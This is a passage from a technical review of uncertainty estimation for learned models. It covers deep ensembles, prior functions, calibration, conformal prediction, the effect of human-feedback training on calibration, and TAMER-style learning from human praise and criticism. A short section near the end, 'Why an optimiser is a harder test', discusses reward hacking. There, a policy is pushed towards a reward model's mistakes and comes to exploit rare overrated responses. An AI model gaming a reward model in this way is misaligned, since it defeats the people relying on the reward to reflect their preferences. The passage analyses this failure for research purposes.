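The clearest benefit in Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark came when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. Each method started with 10 labelled examples and added 10 more at a time. The Bayesian methods chose the examples on which their sampled models disagreed most, while the others chose those with the highest predictive entropy. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA assigned better probabilities to the test answers than ordinary fine-tuning did, and ScalaBL did especially well. An agent starting to learn from incremental feedback also has few labels and can choose which to request next, although people's preferences are much noisier than the correct formula for a curve.

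## What does training several networks add?

Most single-network methods start from one trained solution and estimate how far its weights could move while still fitting the data. Ensembling trains more networks, each from a new random start, to find other solutions.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard method. Each network in the ensemble outputs a distribution, either class probabilities or a mean and a variance, and trains on the log loss. The networks share an architecture but start from different random weights, and each trains independently on the whole dataset in its own random order. For classification, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities. For numerical outputs, it averages their means, and the ensemble's variance is the total from the variance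 decomposition, which includes the networks' disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend an ensemble of five networks and report that most of the benefit comes from the first few. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, five together had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%. The average negative log probability of the correct label fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79.

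Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared ensembles of five small networks with Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard regression datasets. The ensembles usually assigned similar or higher probabilities to the true values. On a dataset of building energy use, their average negative log probability was 1.38, against 1.99 for dropout (lower is better). The ensembles' average predictions were sometimes slightly less accurate, which the researchers attribute to training on the log loss instead of squared error.

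Another test showed letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits. Dropout gave some letters a confident label, while the ensemble's predictions became less confident as members were added. The members agreed most about the letter I because it looks like a 1, even though none of them had been trained on letters.

### Why different starts lead to different solutions

The loss of a neural network has many minima. Some of them give the same function, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the networks' predictions as well as their weights. Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights had changed a lot. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. A straight line between two such solutions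 passes through weights with a high loss. Curved paths with a low loss exist, but the predictions change along them.

Fort and colleagues then measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their measure is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition, up to a constant factor. It was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for networks made by adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights of one solution. This may explain why ensembles often do better than variational methods on unfamiliar data. An ensemble samples several solutions, while a variational approximation usually describes the area around one.

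### When the members agree without evidence

Starting the members of an ensemble from different random weights doesn't guarantee that they will disagree after training. Linear regression with a weight penalty has only one minimum, so every member converges to it. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that a plain ensemble then shows no uncertainty, however little data there is.

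The problem remains without the penalty. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2=0$ in every training example. The data has no effect on $w_2$, so each member keeps the value it started with. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.01, the members' predictions at $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ also have a standard deviation of 0.01, although the data is compatible with any prediction there. The initialisation scale alone determines this spread, and engineers usually choose that scale to make training stable, not to express a belief about the answer.

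The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. Osband and colleagues note that if an agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. The ensemble then gives the agent no reason to explore.

Ensemble members with the same architecture also tend to extrapolate similarly, so adding more of them may not help much. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger (2026) built ensembles whose members represent the distribution of future rewards in different ways. In difficult exploration tasks, these small ensembles did better than larger ones with identical members.

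### Randomised prior functions

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each member a second network with random weights that never change. Member $k$ predicts

$$f_{\theta_k}(x) + \beta\,p_k(x),$$

where $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trained network, $p_k$ the fixed one, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the fixed one. Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$, so that the sum fits the data. Where there are plenty of examples, the trained part learns to cancel the differences between the fixed parts. Elsewhere nothing in the data corrects them, and the members can go on disagreeing.

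In a linear model, this procedure can reproduce the exact posterior. Let $w$ be an unknown number with prior mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals $w$ plus noise with variance 1, and four observations sum to 8. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of $8/5 = 1.6$ and a variance of $1/5$.

To build one member, draw a fixed value $p$ from the prior, and add fresh noise with a variance of 1 to each observation to get $\tilde y_i$. Then choose $\theta$ to minimise

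$$\sum_{i=1}^4 (\tilde y_i - p - \theta)^2 + \theta^2 .$$

The member's estimate is $w = p+\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{p + \sum_i \tilde y_i}{5} .$$

Across many members, this estimate has mean $8/5$ and variance $(1+4)/25 = 1/5$, and both match the posterior. Osband and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

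The table shows what each ingredient contributes in this example. It gives the standard deviation of $w$ across a very large ensemble, with the same weight penalty in every case.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Neither ingredient | Fixed prior values only | Noisy data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

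Without data, all the disagreement has to come from the prior values. With 100 observations, nearly all of it comes from the noise.

For deep networks there is no such proof, but the exploration experiments are encouraging. In one, an agent crossed an $N \times N$ grid, dropping one row per step and moving left or right. Each move to the right gave a small negative reward, and the agent reached the positive reward only by moving right at every step. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. Osband and colleagues' agent had an ensemble of 20 members and chose one at random to follow for each attempt. With prior functions, it solved grids up to the largest size tested, $N=60$, and the number of attempts grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without prior functions failed on the larger grids, as did ensembles with a penalty that pulled each member towards its own starting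 weights.

In a second task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, with a penalty for each movement. Only the ensemble with prior functions achieved a positive score. This ensemble also avoids the problem that variational value estimates have with long-term rewards. Each member learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, so disagreement about a later state also produces disagreement about earlier ones.

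### When bootstrapping helps

The noise in the linear example is a form of bootstrapping, which means training each member on a randomly altered version of the data. The classic version draws $N$ examples with replacement from a dataset of $N$, so for large $N$ each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this resampling made their ensembles worse. Random starts already made the networks differ, and resampling left each network with fewer distinct examples to learn from.

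Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that the benefit of bootstrapping depends on whether some parts of the data are more informative than others. In the table, prior values alone give too small a spread. Multiplying them by $\sqrt5$ would correct this after four observations, but after 100 the factor would have to be $\sqrt{101}$. Careful tuning of the factor can make up for the lack of bootstrapping if all inputs have similar amounts of evidence, but no single factor gives the right spread everywhere if the evidence is much better for some inputs than for others.

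Their experiments with ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 fit this account. With the low-noise original labels, bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned prior functions, and leaving out half the examples for each member made the predictions worse. They then gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. With these labels, leaving out 10% or 25% of the examples for each member improved joint predictions, meaning predictions of several labels together. Human preferences may be more like the second case, since people agree about some comparisons and split evenly on others.

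### Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) puts all these methods into one framework. An epistemic neural network computes $f_\theta(x,z)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a random index drawn from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. If the output changes with $z$, the network is uncertain in a way that more data might resolve. In an ensemble, $z$ identifies a member network. In a variational method, $z$ is the random draw that determines the weights.

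The index matters most when the network predicts several labels at once. The joint prediction is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \int P_Z(dz)\prod_{i=1}^n \hat P(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

All $n$ predictions use the same $z$, so one answer can carry information about the others. An ordinary network has to multiply its separate probabilities, which treats the answers as independent.

Osband, Wen and colleagues give the example of a drawing that people might label as a rabbit or a duck. One model has learned that people are evenly split. Another predicts that everyone will say "rabbit" for half of its values of $z$, and that everyone will say "duck" for the other half. Both give a 50% chance that a single person says "duck". For ten people all saying "duck", the first model gives a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1% (a negative log probability of 6.93), while the second gives 50% (a negative log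 probability of 0.69).

The difference can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent answers 100 people and can use either a familiar style, worth 0 each time, or a new style, worth 1 if the person likes it and −1 if not. The predicted chance that any one person likes the new style is 50%, whether people's reactions are independent or everyone has the same taste. If reactions are independent, the new style is worth 0 on average, however often the agent uses it. If everyone has the same taste, the agent should try it once and continue only if the first person likes it, which gives an expected total of $0.5\times100 - 0.5\times1 = 49.5$.

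Osband, Wen and colleagues prove more generally that a model with a small log loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing in some problems, while a small joint log loss guarantees near-optimal decisions. Prior functions seem to help mainly with joint predictions. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' tests, ensembles with and without prior functions predicted single labels about equally well, but those with them were clearly better at predicting several labels together.

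### Making ensembles cheaper

An ensemble of $M$ full networks needs $M$ times the parameters and $M$ times the computation for training and prediction, though the members can train in parallel. For large models, most designs share part of the network among the members to save parameters and computation.

The usual method is to share a backbone, the layers that turn an input into features, and give each member its own small output head. If a head has 1% of a network's parameters, ten heads on one backbone need 1.09 times the parameters of a single network, rather than ten times. Osband and colleagues shared the image-processing layers for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long gaps between rewards, and prior functions still made a large difference to exploration. However, the heads can differ only in how they use the backbone's features, so each head must give the same score to two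 responses that produce the same features.

Osband, Wen and colleagues designed the epinet, which replaces the separate heads with one small network. It takes the backbone's features and the index $z$ as input, and its output is added to the main network's. Part of the epinet is fixed and random, so that part acts as a prior function. On ImageNet, the researchers attached an epinet to an already trained network and used 30 random numbers as the index. Together, the two made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images.

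For language models, each member can be a separate LoRA correction to the same pretrained weights. Ten corrections of rank 8 to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns add only about 4% to its size. But LoRA normally starts with $B=0$, so every correction is zero and all the members compute the same function before training. They also share all of their pretraining. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes evidence that runs branching from the same network after an early point in training end in solutions joined by a straight line of low loss. LoRA members may therefore be less varied than networks trained separately from scratch. Samplawski and colleagues found that Bayesian versions of LoRA often did better than ensembles, which is consistent with this but does not establish the cause.

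Weight averaging takes the mean of a network's weights over the last stages of training. It takes almost no extra computation and often improves predictions, but it produces a single network, so there are no separate predictions to compare. Fort and colleagues found that it works best when the weights are averaged within each run and the resulting networks are then combined in an ensemble.

Distillation has the same limitation when it trains one network to imitate an ensemble's combined output. Some researchers instead train one network to predict how much an ensemble's outputs would vary. Zanger developed one such method and also analysed an older method, random network distillation, which trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the remaining error as a measure of unfamiliarity. Zanger shows that, under idealised assumptions, this error is equivalent to the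 uncertainty of an ensemble, and that a modified version matches a Bayesian posterior.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian, and would one larger network do as well?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is correct and gradually concentrates on it. An ensemble combines its members, which can work better when none is correct. Osband, Wen and colleagues, by contrast, treat the members as approximate samples from a posterior.

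*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a strong argument against interpreting plain ensembles as Bayesian. It studies random feature models, in which the hidden units keep their random weights and only the last layer is trained. When each member has more features than there are training examples and is trained without a weight penalty, the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The variance across members is then the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It therefore measures the effect of adding more units, and in general has no Bayesian or frequentist interpretation.

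That result does not apply to ensembles with prior functions and noisy data, which match the posterior exactly in the linear case. Whether an ensemble is Bayesian seems to depend on how its members are trained, and different random starts alone are not enough.

Researchers dispute whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). As expected, the members of their ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the individual members were also less certain about those images. At the same level of individual uncertainty, the members disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of four medium-sized networks also performed about as well as a single network four times as wide, and the two approaches improved predictions on largely the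 same images.

More recent evidence from language models favours ensembles when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (short pieces of text). They estimated that a single model's loss could not fall below 3.43, however large the model. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members were added. Settings chosen for ensembles, which let each member overfit more, lowered this estimate to 3.27. These limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three members had a loss below 3.43. Distilling eight members into a single model the size of one member kept 83% of the improvement.

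One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theory, is that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful features, while the members of an ensemble learn different ones. This could not happen in Dern and colleagues' models because their features are fixed, so the two results may not conflict.

Neither Abe's nor Kim's team tested whether disagreement among networks helps an agent choose what to learn next. For that purpose, one larger network can't fully replace several. On ImageNet, Osband, Wen and colleagues found that adding networks to an ensemble improved joint predictions more than enlarging a single network did.

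## How far can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

No single outcome can show that an uncertainty estimate is wrong. If a model gives a 70% chance that a person will prefer one response and the person picks the other, the 70% estimate may still have been correct. Researchers therefore score many predictions together, test the estimate on a related task such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, or build artificial problems for which they can calculate the correct uncertainty.

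### Calibration error and proper scores

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, the probability given to the predicted answer, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a reward model predicts the outcome of 100 comparisons.

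| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is $0.2\times0+0.3\times0.10+0.5\times0.10=0.08$.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If each pair of responses appears in random order, a model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the better response. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out this kind of trivial solution in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and also report proper scores, which are best on average only when the prediction equals the true probability. One proper score is the log loss, the negative log of the probability given to the observed answer. Another is the Brier score, the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of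 yes and $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

If the true probability of yes is 0.8, predicting 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and an expected log loss of 0.50. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.69, and predicting 0.99 gives 0.20 and 0.93. Both scores are lowest for the correct prediction, but the Brier score is highest for 0.5 and the log loss is highest for 0.99, because the log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

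With one label per input, neither score can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Separating them requires several answers about the same input, scored together, as with the coins and the rabbit-or-duck drawing. Suppose two people judge the same pair of responses. An ensemble with members at 0.05 and 0.95 implies a 90.5% chance that their answers will match, while an ensemble with both members at 0.5 implies a 50% chance.

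### From overconfident networks to shifted data

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but often worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ECE was 4.85% for a 5-layer network of an older design and 16.53% for a 110-layer network. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test data got worse.

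Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number $T$, corrected most of this. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, setting $T=2$ lowers the higher-scoring class's probability from 98% to 88%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes does not change. The 110-layer network's ECE fell to 1.26%. More elaborate corrections usually did no better on image data.

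However, temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. Ovadia's team tested how changes to the inputs affect calibration by applying 16 kinds of image distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The table gives the median ECE over these 80 distorted versions of each test set, with the upper quartile in brackets. The ensembles had ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
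|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) |
| Ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) |

Calibration worsened with stronger distortion for every method, and good calibration on the original test data did not predict good calibration on distorted data. Ensembles held up best. Extra capacity does not seem to explain this, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help.

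The ranking was less clear outside photographs. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097. Ensembles, at 0.100, were no better than an ordinary network. In a test on bacterial DNA that included unfamiliar species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

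### What a nearly exact posterior does

These methods are approximations, so their failures might come from the approximation rather than the Bayesian approach itself. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates its movement over a landscape defined by the posterior. Given enough time, the positions it visits are samples from the true posterior. The team used 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. It is impossible to be certain that the samples had converged, but the predictions showed no sign that they hadn't.

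| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images and about as accurate as a single network on distorted ones. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than variational inference's were, which supports treating ensembles as a rough approximation to the posterior.

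Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain the weakness in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). The weights attached to them never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes a corner pixel nonzero at test time, each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result on. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, so a single network trained this way ignores the pixel. The same problem arises whenever some combination of inputs is constant throughout the training data. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

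The random weights reflect real ignorance, since nothing in the data shows what a lit corner pixel means, but they make the average prediction worse. Izmailov and Nicholson's team improved results with a prior that gives such weights a small variance, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar features don't matter. That assumption is reasonable for noise in the corner of a photograph but riskier for a reward model, because an unfamiliar feature of a response may be what people would object to.

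### Is spotting unfamiliar inputs a good test?

Many researchers judge epistemic estimates by how well they separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A detector that measured distance from the training data scored 0.991, although it did not estimate a posterior.

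Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built a more direct test. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets, replaced the outputs with values drawn from a known random process, and calculated the correct posterior. They then measured how well 17 methods ranked inputs by uncertainty. The rank correlation with the true uncertainty, where 1 is a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. SNGP, the distance-aware method described earlier, was one of the two best methods for both types.

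Wizgall's team also trained the methods on white wines and asked them to detect red ones. When the red wines lay far from the training data, the methods ranked much as they had in the direct test. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the rankings no longer matched. Ensembles did best, with an AUROC of 0.67, and SNGP fell to 0.55. Success at detecting one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect another kind, or that its estimates are accurate on familiar inputs.

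The direct test also exposed an error that the spread of a posterior misses. Suppose the evidence supports a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but a badly trained reward model predicts 2. The expected squared error of that prediction, leaving out noise in the ratings, is

$$0.3^2+(2-1)^2=1.09 .$$

Even a perfect estimate of the spread would be only 0.09. All the methods tracked the spread better than they tracked the full error. The test covers only numerical predictions on tabular data, but the argument does not depend on the type of data.

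### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in practice?

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy decomposition may carry nearly the same information. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates. Some correlation is real, because ambiguous kinds of image are also rarer in the dataset, but the paper estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

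Later results vary widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one method, although it fell when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 for a video object tracker. *HybridFlow* (2025) presents a method that had lower correlations than competing methods had on most of the datasets tested.

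A low correlation does not prove that the estimates are good, since two random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Wizgall and colleagues could compare the estimates with the correct values of the two uncertainties, which had a rank correlation of 0.42 in their data when epistemic uncertainty was taken as the spread of the posterior. Ensembles came close at 0.36, and dropout was slightly higher at 0.50. One tree-based evidential method had a correlation of 1.00, so its two outputs ranked the inputs identically. At least for ensembles, the problem looks less severe than the ImageNet results suggested.

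*Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, recommends choosing whichever estimator works for the task, without worrying about the labels. This is sensible advice for deciding when to abstain. When selecting queries, however, an agent also needs to tell disputed questions from unstudied ones, or it will waste people's time on the disputed ones.

### Estimates that shrink as models grow

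Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how disagreement between networks can vanish without new evidence. Suppose 24 networks make numerical predictions with a standard deviation of 1. If we divide them at random into six groups of four and average the predictions within each group, the standard deviation of the group averages is about 0.5. With larger groups it approaches zero, although the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in the same way, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

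In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, the predictions of wider networks differed less from one another, while accuracy stayed about the same. The wider networks were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, so the uncertainty estimates had shrunk but ranked inputs no worse. That would be acceptable for choosing which questions to ask, but a fixed threshold or penalty set on a small model could fail on a larger one. Kirsch's hypothesis is that internal averaging causes the shrinkage, though Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

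Smaller estimates can also be correct, since a better model may have learned more. In the object-tracking study, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 for the smallest version of one detector to 0.24 for the largest, and the researchers interpret this as larger models having fewer limitations. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), a study of networks that process data about connected objects, reports low estimates that are harder to justify. The ensemble members converged to very similar functions and still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew.

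Young proves that good training can remove the disagreement between networks that signals epistemic uncertainty. In the hidden-bit example from the first section, the best available prediction is 50%. Networks trained on many such problems can all learn to predict 50%, and the decomposition then classifies the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric. In Young's experiments, ensemble disagreement fell roughly a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same.

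### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether a model's uncertainty is correct. It uses held-out examples to turn any model's predictions into ranges that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a reward model predicts people's ratings, and we want ranges that are right 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 ratings that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
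3. Take the 90th error in the list, say 0.8.
4. For a new response, give the range from 0.8 below the prediction to 0.8 above it.

The guarantee needs only that the new example and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the model is badly wrong, the ranges are wide but still contain 90% of the ratings. Dividing each error by an uncertainty estimate before sorting makes the range wider where the model is less certain.

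The 90% coverage is an average over inputs and over possible sets of held-out examples. Suppose 90% of an old policy's responses are familiar and 10% are unusual, and the ranges are right 97% of the time for familiar responses and 27% of the time for unusual ones. The average is 90%. If training changes the policy so that half its responses are unusual, coverage falls to 62% because the new responses are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, even though neither the reward model nor the people have changed.

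Weighting the old examples by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them can correct for the change in policy, but only if the old policy sometimes produced responses similar to the new one's. With incremental feedback, the system can also widen its ranges after each miss and narrow them after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target on the responses that people judge, but not necessarily on the rest.

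### Does training on human feedback harm calibration?

For language models, the policy's own probabilities can also serve as uncertainty estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training, which included human feedback, made these probabilities less well calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

We should expect this from the objective with a KL penalty. Suppose a pretrained model cannot tell a group of questions apart and gives answer A a probability of 70% on each, and A is correct for 70% of them. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.7 on average and the other answer, B, earns 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds on A by $e^{0.4/0.1}\approx55$ and so chooses A 99.2% of the time, although A is still correct only 70% of the time. The probabilities now describe how often the policy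 should choose each answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

Some of the information in the original probabilities survives. By the same calculation, a probability of 60% becomes 92%, and a temperature of 5.8 would return both figures to roughly their original values. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that asking such models to state their confidence in words often cut the ECE by about half compared with using their probabilities.

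Feedback can also distort stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tended to favour responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of quality. These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its current size.

### Why an optimiser is a harder test

Reward hacking moves a policy towards the reward model's mistakes, whereas the damage that blur and noise do to images doesn't depend on where a particular network makes its mistakes.

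Picking the highest-scoring response creates a bias even when the uncertainty estimates are correct. Suppose many responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which the uncertainty estimates match. A randomly chosen response is not overrated on average, but the highest-scoring of 100 is overrated by about 2.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 by about 3.9.

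Errors that the uncertainty estimate misses are worse. Suppose one response in 1,000 mistakenly gets a very high score and a low reported uncertainty. A test on 500 random responses has only a 39% chance of including at least one such response, and one bad prediction would barely change the ECE. A search through 10,000 responses is almost certain to find at least one, and penalising uncertainty would not rule it out. Reinforcement learning can also make an error that was rare in the test data common in the policy's output, because it makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scored well.

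## How does a deep agent learn from praise and criticism given while it acts?

Scalar signals, such as presses of a "good" or "bad" key, are hard to interpret when people give them while the agent acts. They arrive late, so the agent has to work out which action each one refers to, and their meaning can change as the agent improves.

### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the TAMER framework, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent gets no reward from its environment. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how a person will judge action $a$ in state $s$, a description of the agent's situation. It then takes the action with the highest prediction.

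Most reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, because an action may pay off much later. TAMER uses only the predicted feedback for the next action. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the feedback can serve as a label for that action. Learning $\hat H$ then becomes an ordinary prediction problem.

They also found that the agent often needs no random exploration. If it keeps repeating a bad action, criticism lowers the prediction for that action until another action ranks higher. This works only if the trainer notices the mistake and knows that something better is possible. The agent ignores silence, since the trainer may have stopped watching. When choosing an action, it also doesn't consider how much feedback supports each prediction.

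Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Human feedback made early learning much faster than learning from the game's own score, but some methods that used the score cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER agents used linear models on features that the researchers had designed. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced these with a neural network that learns from screen images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The state consists of the two most recent images, each 160 by 160 pixels, which makes 51,200 numbers. A few minutes of feedback would not be enough to train a large image network from scratch, so they split the network into two parts:

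$$\hat H(s,a) = z\big(f(s),a\big).$$

The encoder, $f$, compresses the images to 100 numbers. The researchers trained it in advance on images from random play, without human feedback, alongside a decoder that tried to reconstruct the images from those numbers. They then froze the encoder, so that only the second part, $z$, learned from the trainer. This part has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions, or roughly 2,000 weights. One risk is that the encoder preserves what helps to reconstruct the image, which may not be what the trainer cares about.

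The game runs at about 20 frames per second, so a press of the "good" key could refer to any of dozens of recent actions. Deep TAMER pairs each signal $h$ with all the actions it might refer to and minimises a weighted squared error:

$$\ell = w\,\big(\hat H(s,a)-h\big)^2, \qquad w=\int_{t^f-t^e}^{t^f-t^s} p_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt .$$

Here $t^f$ is the time of the feedback, and the agent was in state $s$ from $t^s$ to $t^e$. The weight $w$ is the probability that the person was responding to that moment, given an assumed distribution of delays. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. The density is then $1/3.8$ per second, and a frame lasting 0.05 seconds within that interval gets a weight of

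$$w = \frac{0.05}{3.8} \approx 0.013 .$$

About 76 frames receive equal credit, although the trainer may have been reacting to only one of them. The method can still work because an irrelevant action should come before praise about as often as before criticism, so its signals tend to cancel out over many rolls. The action that caused a good roll comes before praise more consistently.

The choice of delay distribution matters. The researchers got worse results with a gamma distribution that peaks at about 0.3 seconds and puts less than 1% of its weight on delays over 2 seconds. This was probably because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, which usually happened 2 to 4 seconds after the important action. The uniform distribution puts 53% of its weight on that range.

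To make more use of limited feedback, Deep TAMER stores every signal in a replay buffer, together with the actions it might refer to. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 signals. The network updates as soon as a new signal arrives, and also every 10 steps on a random sample from the buffer. At 20 steps per second, sampling from the buffer adds about 1,800 updates over the session. Reusing feedback assumes that the trainer would still give the same judgement later.

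### The Bowling experiment

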